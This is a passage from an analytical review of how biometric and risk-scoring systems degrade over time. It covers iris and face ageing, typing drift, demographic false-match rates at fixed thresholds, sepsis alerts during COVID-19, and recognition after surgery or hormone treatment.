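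Ortiz and Bowyer found that second-attempt distances were clearly worse than first-attempt ones. If most failures came from blinks and sideways glances, second attempts should usually look like anybody's first, so some travellers had a lasting difficulty. Ageing need not be the cause, because a poor enrolment picture would create the same difficulty from the first day. Counting how often people needed a second attempt, by years since enrolment, would help to separate the two explanations.

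Besides analysing the border logs, Tabassi and colleagues at NIST ran newer matchers on 3.5 million images that field operators had taken of 622,464 people over about six years. The distances between images of the same person remained stable. Because these distances were computed directly from the images, a kiosk's cut-off did not limit them. They are therefore stronger evidence against widespread ageing than the logs. They are less informative about whether a minority of people's irises are changing, because the overall distribution could remain stable even if they were.

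### Pupils, picture quality and cameras

When the pupil widens, the iris becomes a narrower ring, which squeezes its texture. Software stretches the ring back to a standard width, but not perfectly, so two pictures with different pupil sizes match less well. Brighter lights can change pupil size within seconds. If a laboratory's lighting changes from one year to the next, the poorer matches can look like an effect of ageing.

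Baker and colleagues checked for this and found only a weak correlation, 0.217, between the change in an iris's pupil differences and the change in its match scores. They concluded that dilation could not explain their result. But for 46 independent irises, a correlation at least that far from zero would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. Dilation probably contributed to the increase, even if it did not cause all of it.

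The evidence is clearer for a second Notre Dame collection, from 2008 to 2010, in which pupils were noticeably narrower in the last year. When Tabassi and colleagues adjusted the distances for differences in pupil dilation, the apparent ageing largely disappeared. Grother and colleagues say that changing the lights alone could have produced the same rise in errors within minutes.

Bowyer, in *Comments on Iris Template Aging and IREX VI*, drew a different conclusion from a similar calculation. In a simple regression, distance rose by 0.000035 a day. Adding the difference in dilation to the regression reduced this to 0.000014. Bowyer argued that when two causes change together, a regression cannot reliably separate their effects, so NIST might have attributed some of the effect of time to dilation. This is a real problem in the Notre Dame data, where pupil size changed systematically between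 sessions, but a minor one at NEXUS, where pupil size (as a share of iris size) fell by only 0.014 per decade and typically varied by 0.047 between visits in the same eye.

Blur, eyelashes and half-closed eyes can also be mistaken for an effect of time if they become more common over the years. *Linear regression analysis of template aging in iris biometrics* therefore includes sharpness, contrast, visible iris area and pupil size in its models. It uses 583 images of 58 irises taken up to nine years apart. Time had a statistically significant effect in all 29 models, and with one matcher the distance rose by about 0.007 a year. But most of the images date from 2003–2004 or 2010–2011, so any unmeasured difference between those two periods counts as an effect of time. The study also uses ordinary regression, which, unlike the mixed-effects method, ignores which eye each comparison came from.

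The camera is harder to rule out as a cause. Baker and colleagues used the same one for four years, which avoided the large jump that comes from changing models but meant that the camera aged along with the people. They list sensor changes among the causes they rejected, and *Linear regression analysis of template aging in iris biometrics* cites a separate study of sensor ageing that found no explicit trend. Camera wear is therefore an unlikely explanation for the Notre Dame results, though the evidence is thin.

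### Children and the age at enrolment

The quality of a child's enrolment also depends on age, because a four-year-old has trouble holding still and looking at the camera. *Nine Years of Pediatric Iris Recognition* followed 276 children who enrolled between the ages of 4 and 12, and used one model of camera throughout. Only 26 of them had failed matches, mostly because of blur, hair or half-closed eyes, and these children often matched at a later session.

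The study's conclusion that children's development explains the falling scores in the VeriEye program is less secure than it sounds. A child's current age is always the age at enrolment plus the years since then, so a regression cannot separate all three. Suppose that scores follow this invented rule:

score = 500 + 2 × age at enrolment − 7 × years since enrolment.

Since the years since enrolment are the current age minus the age at enrolment, the same rule can be written as

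score = 500 + 9 × age at enrolment − 7 × current age.

One version describes an ageing template and the other a developing child, but both predict the same score for every child at every visit, so no amount of data can show which is right. The effect of time on VeriEye's scores vanished only in a model that included all three quantities. The researchers themselves say that model violates this mathematical limit, and it produced an answer only because they had recorded ages in whole years. In the models with two quantities, VeriEye's scores still fell over time. For OpenIris, current age made almost no difference once the model included elapsed time, so the modest ageing the study reports there is somewhat better supported.

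The study also calls pupil dilation a dominant influence, with an effect of 3.0 to 3.5 standard deviations in VeriEye. That figure compares identical pupils with the largest mathematically possible difference in dilation, which no real eye would show. A more realistic difference of 0.1 would change the score by about 0.3 standard deviations, less than the change of about 0.5 for eight years of elapsed time in the same model.

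Whatever the cause, error rates stayed low. VeriEye's false non-match rate rose from 0.10% at the shortest intervals to 0.20% at the longest, and OpenIris's rose from 0.07% to 0.33%. The choice of threshold had a larger effect than the passage of time. OpenIris would have rejected 2.65% of same-person comparisons overall at its default threshold of 0.35, but the researchers raised the threshold to 0.42, where it rejected 0.29%. They chose that value using all nine years of data, which an operator would not have when setting a threshold.

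### How fingerprint scores can fall without more errors

In a larger study published in 2015, Soweon Yoon and Anil Jain examined repeated fingerprints from more than 15,000 people over up to twelve years. Here too, same-person scores fell as the time between prints grew, but accuracy largely held. *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (Parkinson, Khan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the finding as minimal degradation with controlled image quality.

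The quality of a print affects whether a falling score causes an error. Suppose that a matcher accepts scores of 50 or more and that everyone loses 3 points a year. After twelve years, a person whose clear enrolment print started at 200 would score 164 and still be accepted, while a person whose smudged print started at 80 would score 44 and be rejected. A study can therefore find a definite fall in scores and almost no fall in accuracy if most of its prints are clear. An agency with many poor prints should not rely on that result.

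### Typing over eight weeks

How a person types is a habit and can change much faster than a body part. Some systems add a check to the password by measuring how long each key stays down and the pauses between keys. Parkinson and colleagues reported in September 2026 on 85 people who had typed 40 set passwords, four times each, in eight weekly sessions. The table gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common.

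| Matcher | Same week | 1 week later | 4 weeks later | 7 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer network | 14.6% | 18.4% | 22.6% | 25.5% |
| Gradient-boosted classifier | 17.2% | 20.6% | 24.5% | 27.0% |
| Simple distance measure | 21.0% | 24.2% | 28.3% | 33.1% |
| Recurrent network | 27.2% | 29.0% | 33.4% | 37.1% |

Errors rose with every additional week for all four matchers, and their ranking never changed. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that a designer can choose a matcher on same-session accuracy and deal with ageing separately. That holds for the equal error rate, but few systems would run at a setting that accepts a quarter of strangers. When the researchers fixed the false match rate at 1%, the transformer, which ranked first on equal error rate, rejected 86.4% of genuine attempts, while the gradient-boosted classifier rejected 79.7%. A designer who relied on the equal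 error rate would therefore have chosen the worse of the two for that setting, though neither would be usable.

For three of the four matchers, the error rate rose most in the first week. Two samples typed in one sitting match unusually well because the typist's mood, chair and keyboard are the same. Losing this advantage probably explains part of the first week's increase. Baker and colleagues left same-session pairs out of their iris study for a similar reason. From the first week to the seventh, the error rates rose by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points a week, a little less than the 1.7 that Parkinson and colleagues estimate for the whole period.

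The change of keyboard is another confounder. In week 5, a COVID-19 lockdown moved participants from university computers to their own. If they kept using their own computers, every comparison across four or more weeks is between old and new equipment, but only one in seven of the one-week comparisons is. The change could therefore explain some of the increase in error up to a four-week gap, but not the increase at longer gaps, where every comparison includes it. In the researchers' own model, the new equipment accounts for only half a percentage point of error.

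Practice may explain more, because only the first week's samples are old enough for a seven-week comparison, and people were then typing the passwords for the first time. Their rhythm would have changed as they got used to the passwords. An employee with a new password is in much the same position, so there is still reason to expect early errors. The drift might well slow down once the password becomes familiar, but eight weeks are too few to tell.

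The researchers also set a new threshold for each gap, so the results show how well the samples could be told apart with the best available setting. A company that kept the same threshold would probably reject more genuine users as their typing changed.

They were cautious about whether some matchers lose accuracy faster than others. The recurrent network's errors grew more slowly than the simple distance measure's in both statistical models, but the results for the other two matchers depended on which statistical model was used. Retraining the recurrent network on identical data also changed its error rates considerably. Its errors may have grown more slowly only because it started with a 27% error rate and had less accuracy to lose.

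### Which rates of drift are comparable

The studies report drift as differing bits, standard deviations of the score, or percentage points of error. The table puts their results side by side as far as the published figures allow.

| Trait and study | Rise in Hamming distance per year | Fall in score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Adults' irises, NEXUS logs (Tabassi and colleagues) | 0.0003 | About 0.007 a year |
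| Children's irises, OpenIris (*Nine Years of Pediatric Iris Recognition*) | 0.003 | About 0.06 a year |
| Adults' irises, Notre Dame, adjusted for dilation (Bowyer) | 0.005 | Not available |
| Adults' irises, up to nine years (*Linear regression analysis of template aging in iris biometrics*) | 0.007 | Not available |
| Adults' faces, police photographs (Deb and colleagues) | Not applicable | 0.10 to 0.14 a year |
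| Children's faces (Singh and colleagues) | Not applicable | About 0.27 a year |
| Typing, after the first week (Parkinson and colleagues) | Not applicable | About 0.07 to 0.09 a week |

The Hamming distances are the easiest to compare because they all measure the share of bits that differ between two iris codes. The estimates for adults differ more than twentyfold. Different software may explain some of this, but most of it probably comes from the uncontrolled lighting and small samples in the laboratory studies, and from some underestimation in the border logs. The true figure for a healthy adult is probably closer to NIST's, since its separate collection of field images also showed no trend.

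The standard deviations are only roughly comparable. The NEXUS figure uses the variation in one person's own distances, while the face and children's iris figures use the wider variation across everybody's comparisons. The typing figure is converted from the equal error rates, assuming that scores follow bell curves of equal width. Even so, the differences are large enough to remain clear despite considerable error. A typing template loses about as much in one or two weeks as an adult's face photograph does in a year, and irises change more slowly than faces.

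Error rates are the least comparable results because they depend on the threshold. Baker and colleagues found a 70% rise in false rejections with VeriEye, which cannot be compared directly with the 1.7 points a week found for typing because the 70% is relative. It could mean a rise in the rejection rate from 0.1% to 0.17% or from 10% to 17%.

Researchers can use the intraclass correlation as a common index for any trait. It is the share of the variation in a measurement that comes from lasting differences between people. Friedman, Stern and colleagues (2020), in *Why Temporal Persistence of Biometric Features Is So Valuable for Classification Performance*, found that features with a higher value gave higher same-person scores, while the typical score for different people hardly changed. But the value depends on the time between measurements. The study's eye-movement recordings were about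 20 minutes apart, so a high value there isn't evidence that the trait would stay the same for a year.

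## When the population changes and the threshold does not

The studies of faces, irises and typing follow individuals over time. When the mix of users changes instead, the threshold becomes the out-of-date reference, because it was chosen for an earlier mix.

### Error rates at a single threshold

According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a recognition system applies one threshold to everybody because it usually cannot be reconfigured for the person in the photograph. Operators often adopt the threshold their supplier recommends, which may have been calibrated on people quite unlike the system's users.

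NIST's *FRTE Demographics* measures how much this matters. For each algorithm, NIST sets a threshold that gives an overall false match rate of 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000, then compares good portraits of different people who share a sex, age group and region of birth. The fifteenfold range for men aged 20 to 35 in Grother's 2026 talk comes from a chart of one algorithm's results by country.

| Country of birth of both men | False match rate | Multiple of the nominal rate |
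|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 | 1.4 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 | 9 |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 | 13 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 | 21 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 | 22 |

When the two men came from different parts of the world, the false match rate was mostly below 1 in 100,000. The range is wider when women and other ages are included. Pairs of Nigerian women over 65 matched falsely in about 1 in 72 comparisons, more than 400 times the nominal rate. These figures are approximate, since a second chart in the same talk shows a rate of 1 in 16,000 for Polish men.

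Even the Polish rate is above the nominal one. One reason is that two people of the same sex, age and country are harder to tell apart than two people picked at random. The threshold may also contribute, because in its 2019 tests NIST set it using comparisons of police photographs and then applied it to application photographs. The nominal rate therefore described a different set of people.

False non-match rates differ much less between groups. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reports results from 2022 in which NIST divided the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean for all groups. This ratio was almost always between 1 and 2 for false non-matches, but ranged from about 6 to over 300 for false matches. NIST attributes many of the differences in false non-matches to poor photography, such as too little light on dark skin or a camera at the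 wrong height for very tall people. False matches occur even with excellent photographs, when an algorithm gives generally higher scores to pairs of faces from one group, perhaps because its developer trained it on too few faces from that group. A change in population is therefore likely to cause mainly false matches, whereas ageing causes false non-matches.

Which groups have high false match rates depends on the software. Grother notes that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces. If an operator changes supplier, a population shift that was harmless with the old software may cause problems with the new software.

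### A worked example of a changing mix

Suppose that a group with a false match rate of 1 in 1,600, the figure for young Vietnamese men, makes up a share w of all different-person comparisons at a gate, and that all other comparisons have the nominal rate. The overall rate is a weighted average:

overall false match rate = w × 1/1,600 + (1 − w) × 0.00003.

| Group's share of comparisons | Overall false match rate | Group's share of false matches |
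|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 33,300 | 0% |
| 5% | 1 in 16,700 | 52% |
| 10% | 1 in 11,200 | 70% |
| 25% | 1 in 5,600 | 87% |
| 50% | 1 in 3,050 | 95% |

If the group grows from 5% to 50% of comparisons, the overall rate rises about five and a half times, even though the software, the threshold and the photographs stay the same. The same arithmetic applies to a monitor with a fixed threshold when a language model gains new kinds of users.

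The example is simplified to two groups, each with a constant rate, and most real groups would not have exactly the nominal rate. It also assumes that impostors use the documents of people from their own group, as a sensible impostor would, but NIST also tests "zero effort" impostors, whom it pairs with others at random. With random pairing, only 0.25% of comparisons are between two members of a group that makes up 5% of the people. If false matches between groups are rare enough to ignore, the overall rate rises from about 1 in 35,000 to 1 in 6,100 as the group grows from 5% to 50% of the people. Both rates are about half those in the example, but the relative increase is nearly the same.

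The risk to each document holder at such a gate has not changed. A stranger of the same group who tries to use a Vietnamese man's passport has a 1 in 1,600 chance of success both before and after the shift. The operator sees more false matches because more of the people at the gate face the higher rate. An operator who had measured rates by group could have predicted this increase from the passenger lists.

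### Searches of a whole database

When a system searches a database, a change in the population can raise the risk for each person too. If the software compares the new picture separately with each of N stored ones, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − false match rate)^N,

which is close to N × the false match rate when that product is small. What matters for a person outside the database is how many people similar to them are in it.

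NIST illustrates this with an invented database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men and zero between a woman and a man. A search for a woman who is not in the database returns a false match about 18% of the time, against 0.8% for a man, even though women are the minority. If the database stays the same size but becomes half female, the woman's risk rises to 39%. If the share of women among the people searched for also rises from 20% to 50%, the overall share of searches that return a false match rises from 4.3% to about 20%. Errors increase nearly fivefold when the share of women increases two and a half times, because there are more women both in the database and among the people searched for.

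NIST warns that the formula does not hold for every product. Some algorithms adjust each score according to the rest of the database, or do not make N separate comparisons. For some of these, the rate of false matches stays roughly constant as the database grows. An operator has to test such a system as a whole.

All UK police forces can search the Police National Database with a photograph. The Home Office, the interior ministry, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the software. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, at one of the lower threshold settings, 0.04% of searches for white people produced a false match, compared with 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. At those rates, if black people went from 5% to 10% of searches and everybody else was white, false matches would almost double, from 0.31% to 0.59% of searches.

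According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, and forces argued for reversing the decision. The ICO, the data regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it learned of the bias only in late November 2025. The Home Office said it had since bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias.

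### What a new threshold costs

The forces had a practical reason to care about the threshold, since raising it also loses correct matches. *Demographic Effects on Estimates of Automatic Face Recognition Performance* (O'Toole, Phillips and colleagues, 2011) measured this loss. The study combined three of the best algorithms from a 2006 US government test, so its error rates are far higher than today's, but its design is still useful. It kept the same-person pairs fixed, changed only the different-person pairs, and reset the threshold each time so that 1 in 1,000 different-person pairs matched.

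| Same-person pairs | Different-person pairs | Same-person pairs recognised |
|---|---|---|
| White | White | 66% |
| White | East Asian | 49% |
| East Asian | East Asian | 70% |
| East Asian | White | 85% |

These are the results for moderately difficult photographs. O'Toole and colleagues were surprised that changing the race of the strangers hurt recognition in one case and helped in the other, but the two results are consistent. The same-person scores were identical within each pair of rows, so the difference can only have come from the threshold. It must have been stricter whenever the strangers were East Asian. This software evidently gave higher scores to pairs of different East Asian people than to pairs of different white people.

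In another experiment, O'Toole and colleagues began with only pairs of white strangers and added East Asian pairs 1,000 at a time, until these made up about 13% of the total. The share of white people the system recognised fell steadily. When they began with East Asian strangers and added white ones, the share of East Asian people recognised rose. Across all the mixes, the recognition rate varied by up to 12 percentage points.

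When a change in the population raises the rate of false matches, the operator can either keep the threshold and accept the extra false matches, or raise it and reject more genuine users, including people from groups whose own numbers and photographs have not changed. NIST recommends calibrating the threshold on whichever group has the highest rate of false matches. At a gate that compares one face with one document, this keeps the overall rate within the target however the mix of known groups changes, because the overall rate is an average of the groups' rates and cannot exceed the highest of them. But the system then rejects more genuine users all the time, even when few members of that group are present.

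The mix of people may also change too quickly for occasional adjustments to the threshold. O'Toole and colleagues give the example of an airport where flights from East Asia arrive in the morning and flights from Europe in the afternoon. A threshold that gives the right false match rate for the whole day could be too low every morning and too high every afternoon. They advise reassessing the threshold periodically, but a yearly review that looked only at daily totals would miss this pattern.

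### Hospital sepsis alerts in spring 2020

The start of the COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of hospital patients within weeks. Many US hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model, software that scores each patient's risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and alerts staff when the score reaches a set threshold. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts at a fixed threshold of 6, with at most one per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals by the date of the first COVID-19 case.

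| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35% while the number of alerts rose by 43%. The University of Michigan switched off its alerts in April 2020, after nurses said there were too many.

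Wong and colleagues say that cancelled operations and sicker remaining patients can explain why a larger share of patients had an alert. The weekly figures partly separate these causes. Even if none of the patients missing from the wards would have set off an alert, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be 14%, so emptier wards alone cannot explain the 21% or the rise in the number of alerts. The timing also suggests two stages. In the first two weeks after the first case, the wards lost about 3,000 patients and alerts rose only a little. Over the next three weeks, the number of patients hardly changed but alerts rose by 44%, presumably because seriously ill COVID-19 patients were taking the beds.

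Many more patients may have been in danger, as the alerts indicated. Wong and colleagues did not measure the alerts' accuracy, but they note that more than a quarter of COVID-19 inpatients in the first wave needed intensive care or died. Even correct alerts can overwhelm a ward, though. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals have a limited capacity to respond.

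### Different people or a different meaning

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), are more critical of the alerts, calling them "spurious". They attribute them to changes in the hospital's patients and in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. In the first case, a hospital sees more patients with a fever, but a fever is as strong a sign of sepsis as it used to be. In the second, the same temperature indicates a different risk of sepsis.

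Before the pandemic, a hypothetical hospital has 100 patients with a fever, of whom 30 have bacterial sepsis. COVID-19 then brings in 200 more patients who have a fever but not bacterial sepsis. The share with sepsis falls from 30% to 10%, and software that learned the old figure now overestimates the risk threefold. Raising the threshold would reduce the alerts, but if the COVID-19 patients score as high as those with sepsis, it might also miss some of the 30 patients who need antibiotics.

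The distinction depends on what the software can measure. If it had also received reliable COVID-19 test results, it could have kept applying the 30% figure to patients who tested negative, and the pandemic would only have changed the mix of patients. Without those results, the new patients changed what a fever indicated in every patient.

To find out which kind of change has occurred, a hospital can compare the proportion of patients with the same score who turned out to have sepsis before and after the change. Alert counts cannot show this. If the proportion is the same, the score still indicates the same risk, and the hospital only needs to decide how many alerts its staff can handle.

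The meaning of a measurement can also change when the patients stay the same. Finlayson and colleagues mention newer blood tests for troponin, a sign of heart damage, which are so sensitive that a detectable level no longer has the same clinical meaning. They also cite changes in how hospitals are paid, which led to a measurable rise in recorded sepsis diagnoses. A model trained on the old records would register the whole rise as an increase in disease, although part of it came from changes in recording.

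In face recognition, a new version of the software or a new camera can change what a given score means, so the old threshold may no longer be suitable. Grother shows that pictures of only 32 by 24 pixels can give high similarity scores for two different people, and that turning the head to the side can increase both false matches and false non-matches. An operator who connects cheaper cameras to a watch list might therefore see more false matches and blame a change in the crowd. Photographing the same volunteers with the old and new cameras would show whether the cameras are the cause.

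## Surveys and case reports of people whose appearance or name changed

Surgery, injury and hormone treatment can change a face within days or months, but the ageing studies largely leave out such changes. The evidence on them comes mostly from small sets of before-and-after photographs, patient interviews and a survey.

### Photographs before and after surgery

Richa Singh, Mayank Vatsa and colleagues (2010), in *Plastic Surgery: A New Dimension to Face Recognition*, assembled photographs of 900 people before and after facial surgery. In their study, a neural-network method ranked the right person first in 84.1% of searches when nobody had had surgery, but in only 54.2% when the search compared photographs from before and after an operation. *Plastic Surgery: An Obstacle for Deep Face Recognition?* (Rathgeb, Dogan and colleagues, 2020) lists the results of the main early studies.

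Surgery probably did not cause the whole drop. The collection had only one photograph of each person from before surgery, so the figure for unoperated faces came from different people in a different collection. Aggarwal, Biswas and colleagues (2012) pointed out that the before-and-after pictures were also taken with different cameras and under different imaging conditions.

The software mattered even more. Rathgeb and colleagues ran two deep-learning matchers on the same collection, with the pictures cropped to 100 by 100 pixels. The commercial FaceVACS still ranked the right person first in 99.16% of searches, and the open-source ArcFace did so in 99.51%. The researchers also gathered passport-quality photographs of another 638 patients. At a false match rate of 0.1%, FaceVACS rejected none of them and ArcFace rejected two (0.31%), both of whom had had eyebrow surgery.

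The FaceVACS scores show how unevenly surgery affects people. The threshold was 0.57.

| Operation | Average same-person score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.985 | 0.007 |
| Facelift | 0.962 | 0.025 |
| Eyelid correction | 0.962 | 0.029 |
| Nose correction | 0.951 | 0.077 |
| Eyebrow correction | 0.946 | 0.044 |
| Facial bone correction | 0.933 | 0.095 |

Even for bone surgery, the average score falls by only 0.05, but the spread of scores is more than thirteen times as wide as without surgery. Most patients still match easily, but a few score far lower. Some of the extra spread may come from the photographs, since the surgical pictures came from the web and the non-surgical ones from research collections. Bone surgery was often part of an operation to make the face more feminine, and on both systems one patient who had this operation scored close to the level of strangers.

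Varghaei, Abraham-Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) got similar results in a larger and more recent test, reported in *Automated Assessment of Aesthetic Outcomes in Facial Plastic Surgery*. They tried the face matcher AdaFace on 1,259 patients. At a false match rate of 0.01%, it recognised 99.6% of same-person pairs overall, and 99.5% in a group of 366 people who had only nose surgery. The pictures came from twelve surgeons' Instagram accounts, chosen partly for their consistent framing. Surgeons decide which results to post and may retouch the pictures, and the time since surgery is unknown. Accuracy would probably be lower at an airport gate, because a traveller's passport photograph may be years older than the operation and come from a very different camera.

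Other reviews give much lower figures. *On the Robustness of Face Recognition Algorithms Against Attacks and Bias* (2020) describes a 2019 test in which deep-learning matchers verified only about 50% of surgical pairs, also at a false acceptance rate of 0.01%. Because the threshold was no stricter, the gap must come from differences in the photographs, the models or both. *Facial Recognition Software Use on Surgically Altered Faces* (2022), a review of 39 papers, gives a range of 19.1% to 85.35%. The upper figure matches a 2014 result in Rathgeb and colleagues' list, so the range seems to describe mostly older software and would make a surgeon advising patients today too pessimistic.

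### Jaw surgery and the first weeks of healing

Jaw surgery moves the bone under a large part of the face. *Changes in a facial recognition algorithm following different types of orthognathic surgery* (Kim and Han, 2022) compared photographs of 75 patients taken before surgery and a year afterwards. Microsoft's Azure software gave an average similarity of 0.98 for ten people without surgery, 0.96 after surgery on one jaw, 0.94 after surgery on both, and 0.92 when surgery on both was done to correct an asymmetrical face. The software still recognised every patient. A smaller study of 24 patients, summarised by ENT & Audiology News, found a significant difference only in one group's smiling photographs.

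Soon after an operation, swelling and dressings add to the change in a patient's appearance. *A Facial Recognition Mobile App for Patient Safety and Biometric Identification* reports that a hospital app recognised 31 of 32 inpatients, failing only on a patient with a compression bandage over the face. It would not be worth taking a new enrolment photograph until the bandage came off.

Türe, Subaşı and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of the Relationship Between Septorhinoplasty and Facial Recognition Systems*, photographed 119 nose-surgery patients before the operation and one, two and four weeks after it. They ran eight matchers at the default thresholds and found average recognition rates from 27% to 88%. They concluded that the surgery poses a challenge for face recognition. They also compared pairs of photographs both taken after the operation, which provides a useful check on that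 conclusion. The table gives recognition rates for one of their three similarity measures.

| Matcher | Before surgery and 4 weeks after | 2 weeks after and 4 weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face | 85.0% | 83.1% |
| Dlib | 76.4% | 83.1% |
| FaceNet-512 | 65.7% | 80.0% |
| ArcFace | 55.3% | 55.4% |
| DeepID | 33.6% | 24.6% |
| Average of all eight | 58.5% | 63.7% |

ArcFace failed almost half the time even when both pictures showed the same nose after surgery, so surgery cannot be the reason. An unsuitable default threshold or a fault in how the software processed the pictures is much more likely, since Rathgeb and colleagues had found that ArcFace rejected hardly anyone at a threshold they set themselves. The FaceNet-512 results are the clearest evidence that surgery had a real effect, although swelling may account for part of it. Türe and colleagues compared no pictures of different people,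 so a matcher that accepted everybody would have ranked first.

### Hormone treatment and gender transition

Hormone treatment changes the face more gradually than surgery but faster than ordinary ageing. Mahalingam and Ricanek (2013), in *Is the eye region more reliable than the face?*, introduced a collection of photographs of transgender people and found that matching only the area around the eyes worked better than matching the full face. Mahalingam, Ricanek and Albert (2014) followed up with *Investigating the Periocular-Based Face Recognition Across Gender Transformation*, which used more than 1.2 million images from YouTube videos of 38 people, whose treatment had lasted from several months to three years.

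An eye-region recognition method beat two commercial full-face products at ranking the right person first, PittPatt by 76.83% and an earlier version of FaceVACS by 56.23%. If those are percentage points, PittPatt ranked the right person first in at most 23% of searches and FaceVACS in at most 44%. *Periocular biometrics* (2023), a review of eye-region recognition, reports that face matchers began to fail after only a few months of hormone treatment. *Robust transgender face recognition* (2016) describes a later method that separated the features that hormones change from those they don't, and reached 82.36% accuracy.

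The sample is 38 people. It has over 30,000 frames per person, but most are near-duplicates from the same videos, so the evidence is weaker than the number of images makes it look. Lighting, cameras, hair and make-up in home videos also change over three years, and comparing frames cannot easily separate their effects from those of the hormones.

These results are also old. FaceVACS 8.5 did badly on the YouTube frames, but Rathgeb and colleagues used a deep-learning successor that rejected none of their surgical patients. A matcher sold in 2026 would very probably do better on the transgender collection too, but the feminisation patient whose score was like a stranger's is a reason to test it before relying on it. The test should report each person's scores by months of treatment.

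### What patients and travellers report

Laboratory photographs don't capture airport conditions such as old passports, poor lighting and hurried travellers. For *Assessing facial recognition after orthognathic surgery at automated border controls in airports*, Keshtgar, Keshtgar and colleagues (2019) telephoned all 82 people who had had jaw surgery at their unit over about four years. Fifty replied, and 35 of them had flown since the operation. Six of those 35 had had trouble at passport control, four at automated gates and two with human officers. All six continued their journeys after extra checks.

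Four out of 35 is 11%, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 26%. The rate among those who used an automated gate may be higher, since some of the 35 may have used only staffed desks. But gates also sometimes reject people who have had no surgery, and the study had no comparison group of such people. The result is a good reason for patients to allow extra time at the airport, but it is weak evidence of how often surgery itself causes a rejection.

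Face Equality International's *Facial Recognition and the Facial Difference Community* (2024) covers a wider range of conditions, including burns, birthmarks, facial paralysis and reconstruction after cancer. The campaign group received 60 usable responses. The table shows how often each technology worked for the respondents who had tried it. The rest said it usually worked.

| Technology | Never | Occasionally | Sometimes | Always |
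|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passport e-gates | 12% | 23% | 23% | 27% |
| Bank and other secure apps | 14% | 4% | 29% | 21% |
| Photo-sorting apps | 4% | 11% | 43% | 25% |
| Unlocking a phone | 8% | 14% | 16% | 19% |

Of the respondents who had tried e-gates, 58% said that the gates worked only sometimes, occasionally or never. The survey does not give the number of people in this group, but the percentages are consistent with as few as 26. Face Equality International advertised the survey on social media and through its members and activists, and people who have been stopped at a gate have more reason to answer than people who walked through. The 58% is therefore not an estimate for everyone with a facial difference. The survey also has no answers from other travellers, so it does not show how much worse the gates work for this group.

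The survey also doesn't measure how often an old photograph causes the problem, since someone with a birthmark may look just like their passport picture and still have trouble. A few respondents described a changing face. One avoided travelling near a passport's expiry date because their face might have deteriorated since the photograph, and another's phone had "problems at different stages of my Healing". A transgender respondent said that a photo app sorted their pictures into "about five different people", partly because of haircuts. These accounts show that mismatches with stored pictures happen, but not how often.

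### When the camera never accepts the face

Some respondents were stopped before a system could compare their face with a stored image. One, who had a small, receding jaw, could not register on a new phone because it kept prompting them to raise their chin. Another had one eye permanently half closed by swelling, and passport photo booths prompted them to open it. Replacing an old photograph would not help in such cases.

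Many identity checks also include liveness detection, which tests whether a real person, rather than a picture or a mask, is in front of the camera. *Facial Differences and Biometric Identity Check Barriers* (Che, 2026) describes acid-attack survivors in India who could not open bank accounts or buy SIM cards online because the check required them to blink and their injuries prevented it. In April 2025, India's Supreme Court directed the central bank to require alternatives.

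Face Equality International noticed that people whose condition affects facial movement might have more trouble with several technologies. Liveness checks could explain this, but so could poor matching between pictures of a face that moves differently, and the group says it cannot tell which from its data. An operator could distinguish these explanations by comparing two new photographs of the person taken the same day. If the new photographs match each other but not the passport photograph, the old picture is probably the problem. If the camera cannot produce a usable picture, the person needs a different kind of check.

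### Names and sex markers

A person who changes their name on marriage, divorce or transition fails every exact name check until somebody updates the record. Software that tolerates spelling differences can match Catherine to a record that says Katherine, but it does not help when she takes a new surname.

Updating only some records can create mismatches between them. Suppose a woman has her new name on her passport but not yet in a tax database. An airline that checks her ticket against the passport finds no problem, but an employer that copies the name from the passport and checks it against the tax database gets a mismatch. The same can happen with a sex marker, and a person in transition may have to correct a name, a marker and a photograph held by several agencies with different rules.

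A sex marker can also interfere with a face search. In the low-scoring feminisation case, the commercial software's estimate of the patient's sex changed from male to female. A police force that searched only records of the estimated sex to save time would miss such a person's old record, no matter how well the two faces matched.

### How a low average can hide repeated failure

A name mismatch fails on every attempt, and a changed face can fail almost as often. If surgery lowers a person's typical match score to two standard deviations below the threshold, a gate rejects about 98% of their attempts, and three independent attempts all fail about 93% of the time.

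An average error rate does not reveal such cases. Che reports that a liveness product from iProov had a false rejection rate of 0.14% in a laboratory certification test, with no separate results for people with facial differences. If a bank's 10,000 customers each made 100 checks a year, the same average rate would produce 1,400 false rejections. These could be spread evenly across customers, or they could all fall on 14 people who fail every check.

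| | Every customer fails 0.14% of the time | 14 customers always fail |
|---|---|---|
| Failed checks out of a million | 1,400 | 1,400 |
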